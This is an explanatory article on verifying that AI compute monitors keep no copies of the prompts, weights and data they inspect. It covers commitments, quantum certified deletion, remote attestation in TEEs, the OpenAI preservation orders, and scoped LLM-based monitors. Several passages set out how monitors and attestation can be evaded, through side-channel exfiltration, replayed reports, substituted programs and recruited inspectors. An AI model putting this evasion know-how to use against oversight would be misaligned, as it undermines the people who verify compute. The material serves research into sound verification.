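# Can AI compute monitoring be verified not to retain the data it inspects?

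## What a monitor of AI computing sees, and who fears it will keep a copy

AI compute monitoring means checking the computers that train and run large AI models to find out whether the people in charge of them are following a rule, such as a company's terms of use, a national law or a treaty. It appeals largely because most of this computing is concentrated in datacenters, which are buildings full of specialised chips. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief for one of its advisory boards, gives two of the main reasons for monitoring compute: the most capable models need huge computing resources, and computing on that scale is detectable.

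Many rules concern what the computers are computing. To check compliance with those rules, a person or a machine has to examine the questions people type, the answers, the training material, or the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which for practical purposes are the model). All of this data is valuable to someone else. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so a datacenter's owner who lets a monitor read a file can't tell by inspecting it afterward whether a copy exists.

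### One prompt, there and back

Suppose an employee of a small drug company pastes an unpublished lab report into a chatbot and asks for a summary. On her laptop the report is plaintext, which anyone at the screen can read. Her browser encrypts the report before sending it, scrambling the text so that only a holder of the right key can unscramble it. Someone intercepting the traffic between her office and the datacenter learns roughly how much she sent and when, but little else.

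That protection ends when the message reaches the provider. Software there decrypts it because it has to check her account, perhaps run a filter for dangerous requests, and pass the text on. A monitor inside this software can read everything she wrote, and so can the provider, which may also log it.

The software then turns the text into a sequence of numbers and sends them by cable to a server that holds the AI chips. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable for examination, can capture these numbers on the way. The data it captures depends on the cable and on whether the provider encrypts traffic inside its own building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on all the information-carrying wires between a cluster of chips and the outside world, which carry prompts and answers. Other designs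 tap the cables between the chips, where much of the traffic consists of intermediate results.

Her request finally reaches the chips, which ordinarily compute on readable data. While they work on it, their memory holds the report, the answer so far and the model's weights all at once, so a monitor can see more here than anywhere else on the route. Some processors can shield this memory even from whoever runs the machine, in what engineers call a trusted execution environment. The answer goes back through the same cables and software, and the provider encrypts it for the trip to her laptop.

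### Operator, inspector, monitor

The operator is the party that runs the datacenter and whose data are inspected. The inspector is the party that wants the datacenter monitored, and the monitor is the device or program that examines the data on the inspector's behalf. Many sources use other terms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the operator the "Prover" and the inspector the "Verifier", terms borrowed from computer security. These terms suit the question of whether the operator obeys a rule, but they fit poorly when the question is whether the monitor keeps copies, because then the "Verifier" has to prove something to the "Prover".

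A hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. A forty-page lab report also produces 64 characters. A key holder can undo encryption, but nobody knows a practical way to run a hash function like this one backwards. However, anyone who suspects that the message was "hello" can hash that word and compare the results, so a hash alone hides a long report well but barely protects a one-word answer.

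A commitment uses a hash to show later that data has not changed. Suppose the chatbot's provider gives an inspector a hash of the drug company's report today, with a long random number mixed in to prevent guessing. The inspector cannot read the report from the hash. If a dispute arises in a month, the provider hands over the report and the random number, and the inspector hashes them again. A match shows that nobody has swapped the text. Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that the technique allows data to be "securely identified without revealing any of the data."

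### Who inspects whom

How much a leaked copy would cost depends on the parties, and the distrust between them varies a great deal.

The first case is an AI company that screens its own customers for misuse. The company is both operator and inspector, and the person with something to lose is the customer, who controls none of the machines. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of six companies' policies, found that developers may collect and train on health and biometric data from chats, and on uploaded files. It also raises concerns about the security risk of keeping chats indefinitely. Screening can also put a customer's words in front of human readers. Scott Alexander recounts an example in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Months before a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI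 had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account over scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen staff members reportedly knew what was in the account and debated whether to alert the authorities, and the company's leadership decided against it. For most customers, the harm from a leak would be personal, such as the exposure of a diagnosis or a legal problem, but the drug company might lose a patent.

An outside auditor at an AI company may want access to much more than chats. Harack notes that developers generally give evaluators only "black box" access today, which lets them question the model and read its replies but not see its training data, algorithms or weights. A deeper audit would include these. A competitor who got hold of the weights would have the product without paying to train it, and Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that weights are hard to contain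 because anyone who holds them can copy them undetectably. The auditor also has secrets to protect, since a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a company that kept the questions could train its model to pass. As an example of a way to address this, Harack cites a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, which showed how several organisations could inspect a piece of code together and then run it on data that each kept private from the others.

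A company cannot refuse monitoring by a domestic regulator. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill in the US Congress that would send audit results to CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, and fine developers up to $1 million a day for failing to comply. Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice objected that the auditing and data-sharing requirements "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records." The draft would let developers redact trade secrets from the reports they have to publish about new models, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. But redacting a public report doesn't remove the secrets from an auditor's own files, and a regulator that audits every company could end up with all of their secrets in one place. If those files included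 users' prompts, the government would also have its citizens' private conversations.

Rival states may have no court to complain to if a monitor keeps their data. That data could include the weights of a country's best models and traces of military or intelligence work, and Harack writes that states fear others will use such information to find weak points in their industrial or military systems. Both the inspector and the operator may have the backing of a national intelligence service. Harack thinks confidential computing, the commercial form of shielded processing, is probably good enough for commercial models. But if the United States or China tried hard to break it, he adds, "it might be foolhardy to bet against them." So a monitor acceptable to both an auditor and a company might be useless for a treaty.

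### The main designs

Shavit's paper, from 2023, is the usual starting point for the technical side. It deals with training rather than with everyday use, so customers' prompts hardly figure in it. The design has three parts:

- The chip's built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory.
- The operator keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
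- Governments track the supply of chips, so that nobody can build up an uncounted stock.

Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips. For each snapshot, the operator supplies the hash of the matching transcript, and the two sides jointly check that retraining from the transcript would have produced those weights. Shavit wanted this to work without operators having to disclose their models or data. The design creates extra copies of very sensitive material, but it leaves them with the operator and gives the inspector hashes. The joint check is the hard part because it uses the real data.

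Baker and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation RAND, widen the scope to include prompts and outputs. They consider only computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for months, and describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, another uses network taps, and a third combines sensors, such as power meters, with re-running parts of the work on separate trusted machines. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work.

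The layers differ sharply in what they could retain. A power meter records no text, although the re-running that goes with it needs the underlying data. A tap or a chip feature may have access to everything. People are awkward in another way, because nobody can inspect a memory. Harack makes this point in favour of machines: all parties can examine a program down to the byte and satisfy themselves that it doesn't store or transmit more than the job requires, and no such guarantee exists for a human inspector. (Whether the program they examined is the one actually running is a separate problem.)

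Baker and colleagues count any unauthorised access as a leak, public or not, and they treat access as authorised only if it is narrow and serves to check the agreed rules. By that standard, an inspector who goes back to a stored prompt for some other purpose has leaked it, even if no outsider ever reads it. Baker and colleagues also say that many parts of the technology have yet to be built or stress-tested, and they expect that people could circumvent the chip, tap and sensor layers until research makes substantial progress.

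*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) describes a related design. Hardware at the operator's site produces commitments to each computation. The operator later brings the original data to a neutral datacenter that both sides oversee. The inspector's tests run there, and only the results leave.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, brought the subject to a wider public. It is a year-by-year scenario of what the group thinks governments should do. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises the central bargain. The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones (the group estimates that they could find 98.5%), and move them into licensed datacenters called "whitesites". Each country could send auditors into the other's whitesites, and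 monitoring equipment there would show both sides what the chips are doing. The equipment would take a year or two to get ready. Scott Alexander, who wrote the summary, is not a neutral source, since he discloses that some of his own writing went into the plan and that he recently recommended grants to organisations building this technology.

Several critics called the result a "global panopticon", after the prison design in which a guard can watch every inmate. Alexander replies that the rules apply to chip factories, large buyers and datacenters, which would have to register and accept inspections. The chips cost around $40,000 each, so the rules would not cover anyone's phone or laptop. He compares the scheme to the American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, which annoy doctors and patients but have not turned the country into a police state. He also argues that the surveillance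 people fear already exists, citing the OpenAI case. He notes that Plan A would reduce this surveillance because it calls for "zero data retention" in consumer AI, meaning that providers would promise not to store customers' prompts and outputs after answering.

This is a good answer to the question of who gets regulated, but a weak one to the question of copies. By Alexander's own description, the medicine rules deliberately retain data, since pharmacies must enter each sale into a database that every doctor in the state can open. Zero data retention binds the provider but doesn't cover the auditors' equipment, and other obligations can override the provider's promise. Deletion can also interfere with the monitoring itself. In the scheme of Cankaya and colleagues, an auditor who holds a hash may later demand the original data, which an operator can't supply after deleting it.

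### Official and industry proposals in autumn 2026

None of this autumn's political proposals goes as far as Plan A. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." To the extent that companies police themselves, no outsider holds their data, and whether copies are kept is a matter between them and their customers.

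Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies give embedded outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Anthropic committed to doing so. By November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation, the company had begun working with some. Because they have employee-like access, these evaluators are closer to Baker and colleagues' personnel layers than to their taps. They remember what they read, as employees do, and contract and reputation are the main restraints on them afterwards.

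*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports from the leading developers, and one of its sponsors, Celeste Maloy, promises "an outside set of eyes to check their work." The announcement contains no commitment on what happens to the material those outsiders see. The sponsors are still taking advice on the bill's text.

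The firms that build monitoring equipment are more specific. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* sets the goal of letting outsiders check a narrow set of agreed claims while the operator withholds its weights, its training data and its customers' data. Amodo is a hardware engineering company with an obvious stake in the idea, and its system is a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Its work in progress includes hashing network traffic and wiping memory. Lucid Computing runs a testbed where a government-funded team attacks the monitoring mechanisms and publishes its findings, including failures.

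## Turning "no copy was kept" into something that can be checked

Wiping a monitor's memory does not prove that no copy was kept, because the monitor could have sent one elsewhere before the wipe. Suppose a monitor reads the drug company's lab report at 10:00, finds nothing wrong with it, and sends it to a computer in another building at 10:01. At 10:05 it overwrites all of its memory with random numbers, which also destroys any record of the transfer. When the operator's engineers take the device apart, they find no trace of the report, just as they would if the monitor had never sent it.

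A better wipe or a closer examination would not help, because the only difference between the two cases is in the other building. The operator would have to search that building and everywhere else a copy might be. Finding a copy would prove that the inspector had cheated, but a search that found nothing would prove very little. *Verification for International AI Governance* lists this "asymmetric burden of proof" among the basic difficulties of checking AI agreements.

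### Deletion by an honest party

Cryptographers have worked on a related problem from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and similar laws let people demand that a company erase their data. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) sets out to define what a company must do to comply.

Their standard, deletion-compliance, compares two histories. In the real one, a user gives data to a company and later asks for its deletion. In the ideal one, the same user stays silent throughout. The company complies if nobody can tell afterwards which history took place, even with access to the company's memory and to everything that outsiders received from it. Formally, let D be any test that takes this material and outputs 1 or 0. For every such test, the company must satisfy

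|Pr[D(real) = 1] − Pr[D(ideal) = 1]| ≤ ε

where ε is negligibly small. If ε is zero, the compliance is perfect.

This standard is demanding. Erasing a file can leave a gap between neighbouring files that reveals the erased file's size and sometimes its owner. A machine-learning model trained on the file may have memorised parts of it. A company that leaves either kind of trace fails the standard, although Garg and colleagues read the GDPR as requiring the company to delete only the data itself, not what it derived from the data.

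Under the strict definition, the company also may not pass the data to anyone else, because it can't delete what others hold. This is a problem for a monitor, whose purpose is to report to someone. A monitor that reports "this prompt broke the rule" fails the definition, because it would not have sent that message if the user had submitted nothing. A statistical report might pass. Garg and colleagues show that a company need not revise a stored result if it used differential privacy, which adds enough randomness to hide any one person's effect on the result. They also give a weaker, conditional definition for companies that share data, such as a small storage firm that rents its disks from a larger one. It applies only if the recipients also delete on request.

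None of this lets the user check anything. Garg and colleagues assume an honest company that wants to delete the data and needs to know whether its systems really do. They don't try to help the company prove the deletion to a user, which they call "impossible in general" because a malicious company could always make secret copies. A footnote allows for exceptions in two settings. In one, the company has only a known amount of storage, so a test can fill all of it, which is the idea behind proofs of secure erasure. The other involves quantum physics.

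### Deletion with quantum states

*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) explains the goal with a safe. Someone locks a document in a safe, lends out the safe without the key, and later gets the safe back. The borrower can never read the document, even if the key becomes public the next day. Encrypted files don't give this guarantee, because the borrower can return the file but keep a copy and wait for the key.

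Quantum states cannot in general be copied, and Broadbent and Islam use this to build a digital version of the safe. Their scheme stores random bits in qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, and works as follows:

- For each qubit, the sender picks a random bit and one of two ways of encoding it, here called A and B, and keeps both choices secret. Measuring a qubit in the wrong way gives a random result and destroys the bit.
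- The sender scrambles the message with a hash of the bits encoded in way A, together with a further secret random string.
- To delete the message, the recipient measures every qubit in way B and sends back the results. This ruins the A bits, without which nobody can unscramble the message.
- The sender checks the results at the B positions, where they should match the original bits.

A recipient who wants to cheat doesn't know which positions are which. Measuring every position in way A would save the message, but the recipient would then have to guess the B results. With 100 B positions and no errors allowed, the chance of passing is one in 2^100. Subtler attacks fail because of an uncertainty relation. For n qubits, the recipient's remaining uncertainty about the A results and the sender's uncertainty about the B results, given the recipient's answers, add up to at least about n bits.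 A recipient whose answers closely match the B results must therefore know little about the A results.

The sender must not release the key until the deletion certificate has arrived. Broadbent and Islam point out that a recipient with both the qubits and the key could read the message without disturbing the qubits and still produce a valid certificate. The guarantee therefore covers only data that the recipient held but never read, so however good a monitor's quantum hardware is, the guarantee doesn't cover prompts the monitor has to read to check.

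Prompts, like other network traffic, reach the datacenter as ordinary bits rather than protected qubits, so a network tap can copy them. The operator would have to encode them in qubits before the inspector's equipment touched them, and the scheme would not protect against ordinary copies made earlier.

Later work has extended the method without removing this obstacle. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) applies it to public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message to a recipient, and includes a version where the two sides exchange only classical messages. The recipient still needs a quantum device, because an ordinary computer could copy whatever it received. A monitor would need a scheme that let it compute on encrypted data without reading it and then prove deletion. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) explains that the earlier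 method can't be used for this, because it would need a kind of encryption that nobody knows how to build. The paper instead builds on learning with errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard to solve.

### Four narrower claims

For ordinary data, the practical approach is to replace the claim that "no copy exists anywhere" with claims about particular programs, memories and exit routes for data. Four of these claims can be checked.

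| Claim | What it would rule out | What it would not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Only a known program handled the data (remote attestation) | A substituted program that saves or forwards files | Storage features or flaws in the approved program; a second device on the same cable; a compromised chip |
| Nothing beyond an agreed message left the boundary (egress limits) | Transfers through the watched exits, whatever program is running | Copies still inside; data hidden in the agreed message; exits that nobody watches, including people |
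| New data replaced everything in a given memory (proof of secure erasure) | Old data surviving in that memory | Copies sent away beforehand; memory that nobody counted |
| The monitor never held plaintext (hashes, zero-knowledge proofs, multiparty computation) | A readable copy in the monitor, even if its owner is dishonest | Whatever the agreed result reveals; guesses at short texts from their hashes; copies in other devices that did hold plaintext |

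The monitor that forwarded the lab report at 10:01 passes the memory test. A check on the monitor's outgoing data would have blocked or recorded the transfer. Attestation would have helped if the approved program contained no instruction to forward files and the chip accurately reported which program it was running. If the monitor had received only a hash, it would have had no report to forward.

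The claims are stronger together. Suppose the monitor works inside a sealed box, only one agreed message comes out, and the parties overwrite all the memory in the box before anyone opens it. If every step worked, the inspector has only the message. This comes close to showing that no copy was kept, but it depends on someone having found every way data could leave the box and counted every memory chip inside it.

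*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines several of these methods in a design for rival states. The design gives the inspector signed hashes, leaves the plaintext with the operator, and adds physical monitoring and memory wiping. Confidential data may not leave the building, "not even in encrypted form". That rule makes sense because an inspector could store an encrypted file for decades and wait for the key to leak or the encryption to fail.

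### Who might keep a copy

How much checking is enough depends on whom the operator fears. The mildest case is a careless insider, such as an engineer at the inspector's office who unintentionally keeps copies by leaving a debugging log switched on or forgetting about a backup. Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026), in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, count one GDPR penalty for failures of erasure about every nine days. They blame the long-standing practice of designing systems without treating deletion as a basic operation. Even imperfect checks help a lot against carelessness, because nobody is trying to evade them.

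A dishonest inspector wants to keep a copy of the data, and if it designed the monitor, it could have prepared the theft in advance. A dishonest operator may break the agreed rule and then use privacy as an excuse to block the monitor, or it may falsely accuse the inspector of theft.

Attestation depends on a key inside the vendor's chip. A vendor that built in a weakness, by choice or because its government demanded it, could undermine the check for everyone, even if the vendor had no interest in the data. Cankaya doubts that rival states will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments".

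A state can act in any of these roles. In Cankaya's worst case, each side is a government allied with all its domestic companies, and has the best hacking ability in the world. The inspecting side might smuggle data out through the optical fibre that carries the permitted hashes, or through a side channel such as radio emission. It might also recruit the inspectors and guards. To counter recruitment, Cankaya suggests inspection teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch each other.

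### Would fear of detection stop it?

Cankaya doesn't expect to block every attack by such an opponent. The design relies partly on deterrence, and takes its reasoning from *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, a paper by the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. A covert adversary is one that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. As Cankaya summarises the condition, the threat of detection deters cheating when

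p × C > G

where p is the probability of detection, C is the cost of getting caught and G is the expected gain. An open enemy can attack as often as it likes, but a covert one has to stay hidden every time.

Random checks work well against an operator who secretly runs forbidden jobs on monitored chips. If the checks have only a 1% chance of catching each job, the chance of catching at least one in 300 is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

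Deterrence works much less well against silent copying. An inspector needs to steal a set of weights only once, so the 1% chance of detection doesn't accumulate over repeated violations, and the penalty would have to be more than 100 times the gain. Detection becomes even less likely once the copy is out, because an intelligence service can study it for years without showing it to anyone, and if the chance of detection falls to zero, no penalty is large enough to deter copying.

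Cankaya concedes that an attacker could also rehearse in secret on a replica of the monitoring equipment and use only the attacks that worked reliably, but replies that a real attack would still have to get through every layer of defence at once. This is a fair point about how hard it would be to steal the data, but it doesn't help an operator find out a year later whether someone did.

Even a detected anomaly may not prove cheating. A mismatched hash could also come from a software fault or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, and a covert adversary can pass off cheating as one of these errors. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a procedure for disclosing more and more information until they can determine whether the cause was error or malice. But if the inspector is suspected of copying data, it would have to open its own equipment, and perhaps its own networks, to examination.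 A state that is reluctant to let foreigners into its datacenters is unlikely to welcome that.

Deterrence does work to some extent at the points where data could leave, because data takes time to cross a boundary. A trillion weights at one byte each would take about three months to leak through a hidden channel of one megabit per second, so the operator's sensors would have many chances to detect the leak. A lab report of 30 kilobytes would take a quarter of a second. Monitoring the boundary might therefore protect a model's weights fairly well but a single prompt hardly at all.

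### What a promise was worth in 2025

If nobody can check whether a copy was kept, and anyone who keeps one is unlikely to be caught, the data's owner has to rely on a promise. Someone else can easily override such a promise, as a court did in 2025.

The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted its chat logs as evidence. OpenAI's policy was to purge deleted chats within 30 days. It also removed logs from its API (the service through which other companies' software uses its models) after 30 days. In January 2025 Ona T. Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, refused to order wholesale preservation. But on 13 May her *Order* (2025) required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, including chats that users had asked it to delete and data that privacy laws might oblige it to delete.

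The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get round paywalls would be more likely to delete their chats. In a formal objection on 3 June, OpenAI (2025) replied that the publishers had produced no evidence for this. It also called its commitments to API customers "ironclad". Wang had already declined to reconsider the order, and on 26 June District Judge Sidney Stein also left it in place, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

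OpenAI's chief operating officer wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) that the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, and API customers without a zero-data-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, ended the duty to save new data as of 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving the logs of accounts linked to a list of named websites, wherever the requests came from. In an update of 22 October, Lightcap described the remaining store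 as limited data from April to September 2025, open only to a small, audited legal and security team.

The lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025) argue in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that other companies should expect similar orders, and they summarize the courts' attitude as "segregation beats destruction". Companies may also have to give stored logs to other parties. In a related dispute, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed, and in December she refused to reconsider (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025).

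Someone who deleted a chat in June 2025 saw it vanish from their account at once, just as it would have before the legal hold. Without the publicity, they would have had no reason to suspect that OpenAI still had a copy. Keeping it did not break OpenAI's written policy, which exempted anything the company had to keep for legal or security reasons from the 30-day limit. An inspector's promise to delete the data its monitor inspects would probably include a similar exception, and a government inspector's exception might be secret.

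Lightcap writes that the order did not affect customers with zero data retention because OpenAI never stores their prompts or answers. Neither the May order nor the October stipulation mentions these customers, but an order to keep data "that would otherwise be deleted" cannot apply to data that was never stored. Never storing data is therefore a better protection than deleting it later, though customers still have to trust OpenAI's claim that it wrote no log.

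Even a court can find it hard to establish what a company stores. In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked for sanctions against OpenAI, alleging that it had misdescribed collections of chat logs that were already searchable and stripped of identifying details. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that they rely on an OpenAI employee's sworn testimony, which they say contradicts the company's earlier claims. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded in August by accusing the publishers of trying to "rewrite history". If the publishers are right, they spent about two years without an accurate picture of OpenAI's logs, even with a court's powers behind them.

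## Checking which program the monitor runs

Remote attestation lets a computer show a distant user which program it has loaded. The processor hashes the program and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The user then compares the hash with a published one. An operator who has read a program and found nothing in it that saves or forwards data can thus confirm that the monitor is running that program.

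The operator also has to know that nobody can look into the machine while the program is running. A trusted execution environment (TEE), the shielded part of a processor, has to provide both assurances. Gloria Z (2026) writes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an introduction written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that "you can't have privacy without integrity." Encrypting the memory doesn't protect the data if the program inside it sends the data somewhere else.

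Commercial customers mostly want a TEE to protect them from the cloud company that owns the machine. In monitoring, the same mechanism mainly has to protect the inspected party from the inspector, who probably chose the program and may also own the machine.

### From the factory to the first decrypted prompt

AMD's version, SEV-SNP, is a convenient example because Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain it from the hardware up in *AMD SEV-SNP*. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business. SEV-SNP shields a virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer. One server usually runs several virtual machines under a managing program called a hypervisor, which can normally read everything inside them. SEV-SNP is designed to protect the virtual machine even if the hypervisor is malicious.

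AMD sets microscopic fuses in each chip during manufacture to give it its own secret. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same piece of silicon, derives its signing key from those fuses. It starts before the main cores and runs its own software, and the main cores can't read its internal state.

**The measurement.** When someone starts a protected virtual machine, the Secure Processor hashes its initial contents. Engineers call the result a measurement. If the inspector changes one setting in those contents, such as turning "save logs" from off to on, the measurement comes out completely different. Computers load software in stages, and many systems extend the measurement as each new stage loads:

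new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next stage)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a program can't erase the record of what loaded before it.

**Memory encryption.** The Secure Processor generates a separate random encryption key for each virtual machine, even if two start from identical files. Circuits at the edge of the processor encrypt data on its way to the memory chips and decrypt it on the way back. The hypervisor can still pause the virtual machine or shut it down, but if it copies the memory, it gets only encrypted data. The hardware also detects attempts to swap pieces of memory or restore old contents.

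Before sending anything confidential, the user's software sends a new random number to the virtual machine. The virtual machine passes it to the Secure Processor with a newly generated public encryption key. The Secure Processor returns a signed report containing the number, the key, the measurement and the version of the chip's built-in software. The random number stops a dishonest host from replaying a genuine but old report, made when the machine was running a different program. Intel's equivalent, TDX, adds a step. The processor first authenticates the report with a key that no software can access, then a small protected program checks the report and adds a signature that outsiders can verify.

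**The certificate chain.** Gloria Z points out that without further evidence, the user knows only "that some key signed the hash." AMD therefore certifies the keys of its genuine chips, and the user's software follows the certificates back to AMD's root key. The software should also check the version numbers, because once AMD fixes a flaw, machines without the fix are no longer safe. Asad and colleagues describe this reliance on AMD as "concentrated trust in one" party.

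**Comparison with a published build.** A measurement is meaningless until the user has something to compare it with. Asad and colleagues describe it as "identity, not behavior", because the chip will measure and sign a program with a back door just as it would one without. So someone has to connect the measurement to source code that people can read. The best way is a reproducible build, in which the developer specifies every tool and component exactly, so that anyone who compiles the source code gets an identical file and therefore an identical measurement. Gloria Z notes that full reproducibility is still unusual. Many developers instead use a trusted build service, such as GitHub Actions, which signs a statement that the file came from that code.

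A developer could still publish a trustworthy program for everyone and load a different one for a single victim. A transparency log makes this harder. It is a public list of measurements from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. If users' software refuses any machine whose measurement isn't in the log, the developer has to add the special program's measurement too, and researchers can then ask what that program is.

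**Key release.** The user's software encrypts the confidential data only after this check, using the public key from the report. The matching private key exists only inside the virtual machine. Gloria Z stresses the order because a machine that receives data before the check is complete holds that data while nobody knows what program is running. An auditor with secret test questions can protect them in the same way, by withholding the key to them until the auditor has checked the machine.

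### Enclaves, virtual machines and AI chips

Older TEEs such as Intel's SGX protect a single program, in what Intel calls an enclave. An enclave can be small, which makes it easier to review all the code inside, but early enclaves had little memory and needed specially written software. SEV-SNP and TDX protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Developers can move existing software into one of these confidential virtual machines with few changes, and most recent AI services use them.

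This convenience means reviewers have more code to check. An operating system contains many features that could save or send data, and all of them belong to the trusted computing base, the set of parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Developers can shrink this base by leaving out whatever the program doesn't need, including remote login and the tools that install new software.

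Large AI models run mainly on GPUs, which are separate chips with their own memory that the main processor's encryption doesn't cover. Nvidia's H100 GPU has a confidential mode to protect this data. The chip has its own identity, set at the factory, and can sign a report on its built-in software. The virtual machine checks that report, agrees on encryption keys with the GPU, and sends it only encrypted data, so anyone tapping the connection can't read it. The virtual machine can then attach the GPU's report to its own. For the largest models, the boundary must include many GPUs because no single chip can hold the weights.

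*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system, built from an Intel TDX processor and one H100, that is meant to prove facts about models and data to a regulator without handing them over. To prove that a certain model produced a certain answer, the program inside the TEE hashes the prompt, the model, the tokenizer (which turns text into numbers) and the answer, and puts the hashes into the signed report with the GPU's evidence. The regulator can then compare the model's hash with that of an approved model. An operator could use this to satisfy an inspector without handing over the weights, although the inspector could test guesses at a short prompt against the prompt's hash.

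Training data needs a different method because it is often too large for protected memory, and training software reads it from disk in random order. An ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order. PAL\*M hashes each record together with its position and multiplies the results:

h(record₁ ‖ 1) × h(record₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(recordₙ ‖ n)

The calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime number. The product is the same in any order, but changes if someone alters, repeats or replaces a record.

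The added running time depends mostly on how much data the program has to hash. In a simulated chat of 50 prompts with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, the running time rose from 227 to 256 seconds. A single prompt took 43 seconds instead of 15, because the program had to hash the 15-gigabyte model even for one prompt. Calculating simple statistics on a large collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332 when the program read the books from disk. Chantasantitam and colleagues report these overheads as 11%, 66% and 43%, but they divide by the longer time. Dividing by the shorter time gives about 13%, 198% and 74%. The comparison runs also used TDX, so the figures leave out the slowdown from the TEE itself. Producing the signed reports took only about a second.

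PAL\*M's evidence connects inputs to outputs, but it does not prove that the machine kept nothing. A program could produce all of this evidence correctly while also writing the prompt to a disk. The operator would have to read the program to rule that out.

A measurement also describes the program only as it was when it loaded. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026), by several of the same researchers, adds a supervisor inside the virtual machine to check the program's memory writes as it runs. The supervisor records whether anything other than the requested operation wrote to the result. In tests on simple classifiers, requests took between 1.07 and 2.13 times as long on average.

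### A monitoring plan that both sides sign

An AI company that screens chats for misuse needs a description of what to flag and a classifier, which is a program that sorts texts into categories. If the classifier is a language model, the company can switch it from flagging weapons recipes to flagging political opinions by rewriting the description. Customers can't see the description, so they have to take the company's word that it hasn't changed.

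*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes that the AI company and its customer jointly control the description. Both sign a plan that specifies what the monitor may look for, and an open-source language model carries it out inside an attested TEE. The TEE never evaluates questions outside the plan, and both sides must sign again to change the scope.

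A related blog post, *Auditor in a box*, fills in the mechanics and offers a working demonstration. A plan there is a list of steps. Some run a named open model under written rules, and others run short programs that both sides have approved word for word. One example plan works like this:

1. A model compares the AI company's question with the published monitoring policy. If the question doesn't comply, nothing else runs.
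2. Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, applies the approved question to the customer's chats.
3. A simple program searches the result for personal details and blocks figures that cover too few chats.
4. A last check compares the result with the policy, and only then does the company receive it.

In the demonstration, the company may ask what percentage of a user's conversations are about work. It receives the totals and no text.

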